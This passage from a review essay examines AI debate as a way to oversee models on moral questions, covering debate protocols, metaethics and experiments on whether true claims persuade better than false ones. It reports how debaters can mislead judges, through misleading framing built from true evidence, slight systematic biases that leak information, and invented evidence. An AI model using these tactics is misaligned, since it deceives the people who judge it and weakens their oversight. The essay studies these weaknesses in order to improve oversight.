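The doubly-efficient protocol from 2023 avoids the problem by making one debater write out the whole argument in steps that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach its answer through shortcuts it learned in training, and that a version of its reasoning people could check might be far too long to produce. Debating only selected parts takes less work, but it again allows a flaw to go undetected.

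*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then picks one of them and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses points if she gets it wrong. Before the last round, Bob's error is the inconsistency between his estimates for the parts and his earlier estimate for the whole. Later rounds are worth more points, so Bob cannot keep a lead he gained by bluffing once a person checks the final claim.

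Suppose Alice's argument depends on all ten of its parts, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that one part is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. In a single-round version, Alice picks a part and says Bob's 90% is too low, and a person checks the part. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the flaw has not helped her.

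However, Bob could give the same estimates if all ten parts were true. He would then be completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on any part, so an honest Alice would earn very little for exposing him. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small errors about the parts cannot make a large difference to the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if changing each part's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that depends on all ten of its parts being true has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that a majority of studies decides whether a drug works, and two thirds of them find that it does. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

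Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can beat any estimator if it has a stable argument and knows the answers to the argument's parts. They also prove that an honest estimator with a comparable amount of computation can beat a dishonest prover on average, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, which is the safer mistake. Three of the researchers later found and corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

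Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) answers part of the problem of obfuscated arguments, but they acknowledge that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Replying to their summary, Barnes called the technical work impressive but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

A newer protocol has stronger guarantees but the same limit. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of its parts at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter most, and the debate continues there. If Alice's original claim is false, he catches her with a probability of at least 1 in ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64,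 so about 290 repetitions would expose a false claim 99% of the time, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 human judgements if each claim had 99 parts. Honesty is now the best strategy for both sides on every question, not just on average. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

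Many well-known moral arguments are unstable in this sense. For example, the argument that it is wrong to buy factory-farmed products needs all three of its premises: that causing suffering without good reason is wrong, that factory farming does this, and that buying its products supports it. These protocols are better suited to cumulative cases, where several independent considerations support the same conclusion and losing one changes little. Like the original theory of debate, they also assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly, so they don't protect against manipulation or shared prejudice that distorts those judgements.

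### Steering a judge with true evidence

In the physics debates, dishonest debaters sometimes misled judges by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making only true claims. To fix this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round, asking which answer the claims made so far really supported. The honest debater could then challenge the misleading impression directly.

That remedy covers only the question under debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can win honestly, with a correct verdict, and still use the choice, framing and order of the evidence to influence what else the judge believes. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge gives the right verdict but also forms an opinion about who is to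 blame, which was not part of the debate.

A debate about whether a doctor may lie to a particular dying patient leaves the AI the same freedom. The AI arguing in favour might be able to win by showing that this patient asked not to hear bad news, or by describing other patients who broke down when they heard the truth. Both kinds of evidence could be accurate and shift the judge's belief by the same amount. But the second would also lower the judge's opinion of what patients in general can bear, and the judge would take that opinion into the next case. A score based on the verdict gives the AI no reason to prefer the first kind, and gives its opponent little reason to correct an impression that doesn't affect the verdict.

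Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the doubly-efficient protocol, in which the debater gives a probability for each step of a long calculation and the opponent can object if a figure is too far out. If the debater shifts every figure slightly in the same direction, no single shift is large enough to justify an objection, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the direction of the shifts can reveal something about a separate question. The amount of information grows with the number of rounds, so a long debate can convey a great deal even though each shift is negligible. The proof concerns how much the record of a debate reveals, and the researchers did not test whether people would notice the pattern or form false beliefs because of it.

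As a partial repair, Holland and colleagues let the opponent also object to the average error over many rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, which makes a constant push in one direction easier to detect. With a window of 100 rounds, the opponent can detect a push about a tenth as large as before. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater who keeps pushing beyond the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to do the extra checking, and debate was supposed to save the judge's time. The checking also requires a correct figure to compare each statement with, and no such figure exists for how much debaters should say about patients in general when the debate is about one patient.

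## Whether moral questions have answers that persuasion could find

Metaethics, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes as the study of what morality itself is, includes the question of whether moral arguments have a real quality that a score could measure, like the Q in the calculation with 100 arguments. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers and what would make an answer correct, and a changed mind means something different on each view.

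In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith asks whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Suppose a listener, Ruth, rates the practice at 70 on a scale from 0 (clearly wrong) to 100 (clearly permissible). After an AI argues against it, she lowers her rating to 40, a belief shift of −30. The AI's trainers want to know whether this shift is evidence that the experiments are wrong.

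### Facts that do not depend on us

On one view, experiments on pigs are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, much as a star has a mass even if nobody has measured it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls this substantive realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), substantive realists think that a method of answering moral questions is correct because it tracks facts that exist independently of that method.

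Persuasion would then have to correlate with the facts. Let t be the probability that a judge who hears both sides of a debate picks the true one, and assume t is the same whichever side is true. If we had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the experiments are wrong is t after a verdict against them. A judge with a t of 0.5 tells us nothing, and if t is below 0.5, we should believe the opposite of the verdict. Adding judges magnifies whatever tendency they have. If 101 independent judges each have a t of 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but with a t of 0.45 it is right only about 16% of the time.

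Researchers can estimate t only on questions with known answers. They could assume that t is the same for questions about pig experiments, but a judge who is good at spotting the culprit in a detective story may not be as good at judging claims about animals' rights. They could also test judges on moral questions that nearly everyone now considers settled, such as slavery. But that would treat today's convictions as the correct answers, and would favour questions on which today's judges already lean the right way.

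Realists also have to explain why human judgement should track moral facts at all. Natural selection favoured moral feelings that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those feelings were accurate. It might well have led us to put our own species first even if pigs mattered as much as we do. Dale and Saad apply this kind of argument to the choice of values for AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Realists can answer that evolution also gave us a general ability to reason, which has corrected many of our instincts about physics. But those corrections came from physicists rather than popular audiences. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, warns that if finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct physical theory, choosing one by vote would produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as folk physics.

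### Answers that reflection makes right

Constructivists hold that a moral answer is correct because rational agents would agree to it under specified conditions, and that there is no independent fact for the agreement to match. On this view, persuasion under those conditions can't lead to a false answer, because it is part of what makes the answer true. Ruth's conversation with a chatbot falls well short of those conditions, so her 30-point shift is at best weak evidence of what she would conclude after better reflection.

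Irving and Askell's target for debate, reflective equilibrium, is similar. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they set aside whether anything is objectively good, because nobody can yet train an AI on that, and acknowledged that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people.

The dispute is then about which conditions are good. People may disagree about whether laboratory footage informs Ruth or only pressures her, whether she should also meet a patient kept alive by a pig's heart valve, and who should decide which comes first. Deliberative polls, which give a random sample of people balanced briefings and moderated discussion, are one practical attempt to specify good conditions.

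Korsgaard, who calls her version of constructivism procedural realism, follows Immanuel Kant in holding that we must act only on principles that could bind every rational agent. Whether a principle meets this condition has little to do with how many people an argument convinces. The same reasoning is also the basis for the case against deception and manipulation, so agreement won by manipulation would not make anything right. But her central argument gives unconditional value to humanity, meaning the capacity for rationality, and Ruth can't work out from that alone what she owes a pig. Some critics add that the argument implicitly assumes humanity's value as a fact, and so relies on the realism Korsgaard wanted to replace.

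Reflection may also have more than one result. Carlsmith suspects that there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to pigs, although people may still want the extension to follow a method that is recognisably their own. He also describes an AI that can foresee which presentations of a question will lead people to which answers. Suppose Ruth would oppose pig experiments if she saw the footage first, would accept them if she met the patient first, and would stand by either conclusion for the rest of her life. An AI rewarded only for the outcome would choose whichever order earned it more reward. Asking Ruth later whether she endorsed the change would not expose this, because she would say yes in both cases.

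### When a fair process is enough

John Rawls thought that public arguments about moral truth end in stalemate, with each side accusing the other of being blind to it. He saw objectivity as a practical need of people who disagree and still have to decide what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore took no position in his political theory on which moral view is correct. He looked instead for the principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and he thought this was enough for stable cooperation among citizens who continue to disagree.

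On this approach, we learn nothing about pigs from Ruth's 30 points, and we don't need to. A committee that followed fair rules could legitimately license some experiments and forbid others, even if half the public thought its decisions were wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas counts a norm as valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. In that discussion, anyone able to speak may take part, question any assertion and introduce new ones, and nobody may coerce them into silence. Participants must assert only what they believe, and the "unforced force of the better argument" alone should decide the matter.

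AI debate doesn't meet this standard. A debater defending an assigned side isn't sincere, and an AI rewarded for shifting beliefs uses language to get a result rather than to reach an understanding, which Habermas calls strategic action. Lawyers do the same, yet most people accept court verdicts, so insincere advocates don't necessarily make a process illegitimate. But courts also have public rules, appeals, and judges or juries whose authority the community recognises, while a reward calculated from one listener's change of mind has none of these.

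Pigs raise a further difficulty, because the decision affects them but they can't discuss it. Habermas lets participants speak for those who are absent. His critics reply that one person alone could then imagine everyone's point of view, which would leave little reason to insist on a real discussion.

### When there is no correct answer

Moral anti-realism covers several positions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls the topic contentious and unsettled. Some anti-realists think moral statements express attitudes. Others think people use them to try to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts. On either view, Ruth's 30 points measure the AI's influence on her.

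Anti-realists can still criticise how the AI changed her mind. She may have been wrong about how much the pigs suffer or how many treatments the experiments produce. She may also condemn experiments on dogs but accept them on pigs without being able to name a relevant difference. An argument that corrects such errors improves her thinking by her own standards. But once she has corrected them all, on their view, no further change of mind would bring her closer to a correct answer.

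### The objection from Go

One objection to comparing debate with Go is that an amateur can judge a game only because everyone knows the rules and how to score the board. The amateur lacks only the ability to search the enormous number of possible games, and a strong player's opponent checks that search. Debate could help in the same way with moral questions about experiments on pigs only if people already knew what makes a moral argument good and just needed help finding the best one.

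Trainers could try to educate judges until their responses to arguments matched the judges' own standards, which would leave debaters no weaknesses to exploit. But then the education would solve the hard part of the problem, and debate would add only a search for arguments that judges approve of. Also, while no move in Go changes how the players count territory, an argument about pigs can change which considerations Ruth regards as relevant, and therefore how she judges every later argument.

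Habermas offers part of a reply, since he thinks that anyone who argues has already accepted some rules. He identifies these rules by looking for performative contradictions, in which what someone says conflicts with the act of saying it, as in "It is raining but I don't believe it." But rules about who may speak and what they must justify don't determine who has won the argument, just as the rule that Go players take turns doesn't determine how to count territory. Habermas denied that substantive moral norms follow directly from the rules of argument, and hardly anyone accepts his attempt to derive even a general moral principle from them.

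A better reply is that only the people in a debate need to share standards. Dutilh Novaes, in *Can arguments change minds?*, describes two people who slowly abandoned extreme beliefs. Megan Phelps-Roper left the Westboro Baptist Church, which is known for its anti-gay pickets, after long Twitter exchanges with critics, some of whom knew the Bible well, exposed inconsistencies in its doctrines. Derek Black, the child of a prominent white supremacist, cited 12 studies on race and IQ to fellow students, who replied with 150 newer and better ones. Over a year or two, Black gave up every claim, one by one. Phelps-Roper already accepted the authority of scripture, and Black accepted the authority of published research, so their opponents could persuade them using standards they shared.

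Some disputes about pigs are like this. Ruth and a researcher may agree that causing unnecessary pain is wrong, and a debate can then examine whether cell cultures would serve the same purpose. They may still disagree after that question is settled. Seethaler's *Faultless Persistent and Deep Moral Disagreement* distinguishes persistent disagreements, in which people share values and standards of evidence but weigh the values differently, from deep ones, in which they also disagree about the standards. In a persistent disagreement, debate can correct factual errors and inconsistencies, but the two sides have no shared rule for how many cured patients would justify a pig's death. In a deep disagreement, they may not even agree on what counts as an error. The reply therefore supports using debate to remove mistakes from a moral dispute, but not to score the disagreement that remains.

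Even the two conversions are uncertain evidence that arguments change minds. Phelps-Roper and Black listened because the arguments came from people they had come to respect. Dutilh Novaes notes that people who change their minds can't always tell whether the reasons or a wish to belong persuaded them. She adds that people come to believe conspiracy theories through similar patterns of attention and trust.

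### Deciding without agreement

Designers of AI systems can't wait for philosophers to settle these questions. Robinson imagines an AI that must make decisions on which the people affected disagree morally, and distinguishes three kinds of response. A moral response applies a theory or principle, such as respect for human rights, and largely ignores who believes what. A compromise response seeks a fair settlement between the conflicting views, for example by a vote. An epistemic response treats the disagreement as evidence about the moral truth.

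A persuasive AI would have little effect on a moral response once the principle was in place. It could influence the other two by changing the opinions they rely on, and an epistemic response can be surprisingly sensitive to those opinions. Suppose an AI must decide whether to approve a programme of pig experiments. Approving them scores 20 for their medical benefits if they are permissible, but −100 if they are a grave wrong. Cancelling them scores 0 either way. The AI takes the share of the public who think the experiments wrong as the probability that they are wrong, then picks the option with the higher expected value, a rule philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness.

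With 10% opposed: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = +8, so the AI approves the programme

With 20% opposed: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4, so the AI cancels it

A campaign that changes the minds of a tenth of the public therefore reverses the decision, although a majority vote would approve the programme both times. (Near an even split, a vote would be just as easy to tip.)

An AI could use a more careful rule, the "conciliatory" view that we should revise a moral judgement when an epistemic peer, someone equally well placed to judge, disagrees with us. Cosker-Rowland (2017) examines this view in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*. Even on this view, the agreement of a thousand people whom the same AI persuaded with the same argument adds little support beyond the argument itself, because they didn't reach their judgements independently.

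Robinson assumes that moral facts exist, but doesn't think this settles the choice in favour of epistemic responses. People can usually agree on what good evidence would look like in a factual dispute, but often can't in a moral one, so the outcome may depend entirely on a contested decision about what to count as evidence. People may also disagree about which response to use, but the AI has to start with one. Robinson advises making the design choices that carry the least moral risk, meaning the chance of a moral mistake and what would be lost as a result.

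Discussion can narrow a disagreement and leave people better informed, but Robinson considers it only a first step, because another method must deal with whatever disagreement remains. Robinson also expects that many people will rightly be uneasy about an AI that looks for decisions and justifications they are likely to accept. An AI trained by rewarding persuasive arguments would closely fit that description.

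### Helping people disagree

An AI could instead help people understand a moral disagreement and leave them to settle it. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, present CONSIDER, a prototype for subjects such as abortion, immigration and war, where people's opinions are often part of their identity and there may be no principled middle ground.

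Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticise chatbots that aim to move people towards the middle of an opinion scale. Someone whose rating on immigration moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to a chatbot that sounds authoritative. Rewarding such moves, the researchers warn, "risks treating weakened conviction as epistemic improvement".

Their alternative comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that an opposing view may be true or partly true. Even if it is entirely false, answering it helps people understand their own view, which otherwise becomes "dead dogma". Ruth could gain this last benefit even if her position on the scale didn't change.

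A session with CONSIDER has five stages. The user first chooses a topic and narrows it to a concrete case. An AI agent then asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, including their core values and the commitments they would not give up. A third agent argues from that profile and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or about which values should come first. Writing the profile in advance is meant to keep the opponent from gradually adopting the user's assumptions. Finally, other models analyse the conversation. They list points of agreement and disagreement, identify the moral values that featured most, and assess the user's "epistemic humility", including how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

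Sixteen experts tried the CONSIDER prototype in February 2026 and helped identify its risks. Users might come to prefer it to talking with other people, or adopt its summary of their values in place of their own words. They might also treat the conversation as a contest, or become more entrenched in their views. Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies users' values. Dutilh Novaes thinks Mill is too optimistic, and finds no conclusive evidence that argument reliably leads to better answers on questions of value.

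CONSIDER avoids persuasion-based scoring because its developers built it by giving existing models written instructions, without further training. Training it to clarify values would require a way to score clarification. The humility assessment is an obvious candidate, but a model could raise that score by coaxing users to sound less certain. CONSIDER also leaves the decision to someone else, since a regulator must still allow or forbid the pig experiments however well Ruth understands both sides.

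## Whether true claims persuade people better than false ones

Supervising AI by debate depends on true claims persuading people more often than false ones when both are argued equally hard. Without this truth advantage, rewarding models for changing minds would train them to defend whichever side is easier to persuade people of.

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure whether true claims persuade people better than false ones. Carro and colleagues (2026) note a trade-off, because the subjects on which people hold strong beliefs often have no agreed answer. The available experiments therefore cover quiz questions, technology, COVID-19 and conspiracy theories, and apply to moral questions only by analogy.

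### Why raw success rates mislead

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to two-option quiz questions while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose the answer it had been assigned. People chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. This gap of 43 percentage points overstates theersuasive advantage of true claims, because many people would have chosen the right answer anyway.

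Suppose 70% of them would have. Claude's gains are then much closer together:

arguing for the right answer: 88.6 − 70 = 18.6 points

arguing for the wrong answer: 45.7 − 30 = 15.7 points

Claude shifted people toward the right answer by 18.6 points on average and toward the wrong answer by 15.7, a truth advantage of only about 3 points. The advantage is much larger when measured by conversion rate, because 70% of people would have been right without Claude, leaving only 30% to win over to the right answer. If Claude drove nobody away from the answer it argued for, it converted 62% of those who would have been wrong (18.6/30) and 22% of those who would have been right (15.7/70). An AI rewarded for the average shift would get nearly as much reward for misleading these people as for informing them, even though people who knew the answer were fairly hard to mislead.

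The 70% is invented for the example. Liu and colleagues measured a real baseline by having a comparison group take the quiz alone. They found that Claude raised accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones.

Conversion rates are also an imperfect measure of argument quality. People who start out right may know more about the subject than people who start out wrong, so they may resist changing their minds because of what they know rather than because the arguments they heard were weak.

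### Debate compared with a single adviser

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in the debates and one side in the consultancies. The researchers collected 507 human judgements in five experiments, but the main comparison uses only the 92 people who read a debate and the 80 who questioned a consultant. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Yet judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, more than it did after debate.

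The improvement in judges' accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but it brought them only to 57.6%. With only 92 judges, that is too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had already taken sides. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued using reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, in which GPT-4o argued both sides, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies, in which it argued only one.

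Judges with mainstream beliefs did 15.2 points better after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics did only 4.7 points better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by about 7 points when they heard a debate. Their results differ because consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges by about 7 points and raised that of sceptics by 5. A consultant arguing for a false claim persuaded 60.5% of the mainstream judges who had started with the right answer, but only 39.1% of the sceptics who had. Perhaps sceptics are warier of a lone authority, though Rahman and colleagues did not test this.

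The percentages that the two studies report are enough to work out how many judgements crossed in each direction:

| Judges and format | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong | Changes of mind that reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 83% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 47% |
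| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream, debate | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) | 64% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream, consultancy | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) | 40% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics, debate | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) | 62% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics, consultancy | 44 of 90 (49%) | 33 of 131 (25%) | 57% |

Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistaken judges, but far fewer judges abandoned a right answer under debate. Irving and his colleagues at OpenAI predicted roughly this, since an opponent's job is to expose false claims before the judge accepts them.

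The last column matters most for scoring by changed minds. After most of the consultancies, at most half of the changes of mind were improvements. After debate, most were, so a reward based on them would favour the truthful side on average. But the 83% is based on only 23 changes of mind, and in the COVID-19 debates more than a third of the changes were in the wrong direction, and training would have rewarded the debater for those too.

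### When the judges are AI models

Most training would use AI judges, because human judges are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

They also assembled panels of three or seven AI judges, instructed some to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, and had them discuss the debate afterwards. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges who were right gave in more often than outvoted judges who were wrong (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three). In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 18.7% for judges who were right and 25.8% for those who were wrong.

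Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong positions may be more persuasive among identical judges, which would contradict the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The evidence is weak, because the difference in the uniform panels was not statistically significant after adjusting for the judges' confidence, and the models may simply have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more stubbornly. A safer conclusion is that outvoted judges tend to join the majority whether or not it is right.

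In a study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges instructed to imitate particular people, including their COVID-19 beliefs, reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Carro and colleagues tried similar instructions and saw no such benefit. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. If so, debate would probably help less on moral questions, because most judges already hold a belief about them.

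### One AI arguing for either side

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to a single AI adviser over several conversations. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with the adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

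In one experiment, every adviser argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation, which was about the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Participants who had learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the previously reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the adviser that had always been wrong 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38% of the time. This difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that people prefer bad advisers, but it suggests that four wrong answers in a row did not harm the adviser's reputation. Because every adviser was arguing for a false answer, these figures measure trust in the adviser, not whether true claims are more persuasive.

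To measure the truth advantage itself, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record could not give the answer away. The AI won 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. Nearly all of this gap came from people who were sure of themselves:

| Participant's confidence beforehand | AI argues for the truth | AI argues for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
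|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Researchers fitted a statistical model to 677 conversations and estimated that confidence helped participants who had the right answer resist a false argument, but made less difference to those who had the wrong answer. The AI still talked an estimated 60% of the confident and correct participants out of the right answer.

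True claims seem to have an advantage only in conversation. When the adviser gave an answer without reasons, people followed false hints as readily as true ones. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts something like this, since listeners can't evaluate a speaker's reasons without hearing them.

A further experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. The humans won 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while the AI won 78% and 63%. The gap was 32 points for humans and 15 for the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, the AI's lead over humans was also larger when arguing for falsehoods. Claude beat paid human persuaders by 3.5 points when arguing for right answers and by 10.3 points when arguing for wrong ones.

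Part of the human truth advantage may come from difficulty with lying. When human advisers argued for the answer they had chosen themselves, they won 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false. When they had to argue against their own answer, they won 74% of the time if the answer they were defending was true and 26% if it was false. An AI that argues for whichever side it is assigned would have less of this difficulty, or none. GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, sometimes stopped defending its assigned answer and wrote that the answer was wrong, nearly always when it was false. GPT-5, the model in the fourth, never did this in 702 conversations. If a truth advantage depends on debaters being reluctant to lie or bad at it, training them better will shrink it.

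The AI's advantage when arguing for the truth may instead be an advantage when arguing for its own opinion. Jones and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because the true answer was always the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. If the AI does argue better for its own opinions, rewarding persuasive arguments on moral questions would favor the opinions that developers had already trained into it.

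### Facts and what look like facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked which part of an AI's argument persuades people. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI that argued against it. In the standard version of the first experiment, the average rating fell by 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

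When they told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as before. Presenting the exchange as a debate, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, and halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference either. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI then relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. (The experiment could detect only large differences, so some of the other features may matter a little.)

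This result is encouraging for supporters of debate because it suggests that an AI can change firmly held beliefs with evidence, without relying on charm. But it doesn't show that true claims persuade people better than false ones. The AI argued only against conspiracy theories, so the experiments did not test whether false evidence would have worked as well.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI argues for and against conspiracy theories, using four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They chose theories that participants were unsure about, so that belief could rise or fall by similar amounts. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories as false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. With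 the normal safeguards, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the average belief shifts showed no advantage for truth.

Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. The one sign of an advantage for truth came in the first experiment, where 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A reward based on the average shift would not reflect that difference.

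Once the AI was told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in a theory by only 4.6 points but still lowered belief by 11.0. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The truth advantage of about 6 points came from restricting the AI, because listeners had shown little ability to detect invented evidence by themselves.

Together, the two papers suggest that people respond to what looks like relevant evidence. This helps true claims when the evidence is real, but when the AI can make evidence up, it helps whichever side the AI is on. This may also explain why a lone consultant in the COVID-19 study did persuade people better when it was right. When it disagreed with the judge, it won 75% of the time if it was right and 51% if it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues had given it reference sources and required citations, which probably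 made it harder to invent facts.

### Where the experiments conflict

The studies disagree about who benefits from hearing arguments. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only among confident people. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, judges with little confidence in their first answer did best. Of those who began with the wrong answer, 61.5% switched to the right one, while only 11.8% of those who began with the right answer switched away from it. Among highly confident judges, the figures were 33.3% and 13.1%. Less confident judges also gained slightly more from debate in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, although that difference could be due to chance.

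The difference in format may explain the conflict. Someone talking to a single AI, a format called consultancy, can check its claims only against their own knowledge, so people who know little are easily persuaded of both true and false claims. In a debate, the opponent raises objections they would have missed. If so, an opponent is most useful to the people who know least, who are also the people scalable oversight is meant to help. Rahman and colleagues used the same set of claims in both formats, and their results are consistent with this explanation. Among judges with little confidence in their first answer, 76.7% were right after debate and 56.4% after consultancy. Among highly confident judges, the figures were closer, at 70.7% and 63.4%.

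Confidence after a debate may be a better guide to whether judges are right than confidence before it. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, 61% of the human judges who had read a debate were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. This offers some support for Bowman's plan to rely only on confident verdicts, though about one in four of those verdicts would still be wrong.

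### Moral questions and missing feedback

Jones and colleagues doubt that their results extend to subjects such as politics and ethics, where people's views are often part of their identity. Strong convictions might make people harder both to mislead and to correct. The COVID-19 study comes closest to testing this and is mildly encouraging, because sceptics and mainstream judges improved equally after debate. But the judges assessed factual claims that journal articles could settle.

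Someone who takes an AI's moral advice is like the participants who never learned the right answers. If the AI persuades them that a doctor may lie to a dying patient, nothing that happens afterwards will show whether this was correct. The patient may die peacefully, but people can agree that the lie was comforting and still think it was wrong. A bad moral adviser could therefore keep its influence indefinitely, as the adviser with four wrong answers did.

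People sometimes follow an adviser even when they know it has a poor record. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants learned from feedback that their adviser had been wrong four times in a row, yet they followed it 61% of the time on a fifth question they were unsure about. In a survey afterwards, they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

High confidence is also harder to interpret on moral questions. In the quiz, researchers could see that confident people who resisted the AI were often right, but also that 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. When someone who is certain that selling a kidney is wrong resists every argument to the contrary, an observer cannot tell whether that person is right or mistaken.

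The analogy is strongest for the factual parts of a moral dispute, such as whether people who sell a kidney tend to regret it. The true side of that debate could have the same advantage as the true side of a debate about COVID-19, and developers could require the AI to make accurate claims, as in the conspiracy experiment. But a fact-checker cannot verify the claim that a poor person's consent to sell a kidney is not free enough to count.

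## Whether AI can move moral judgements in any direction

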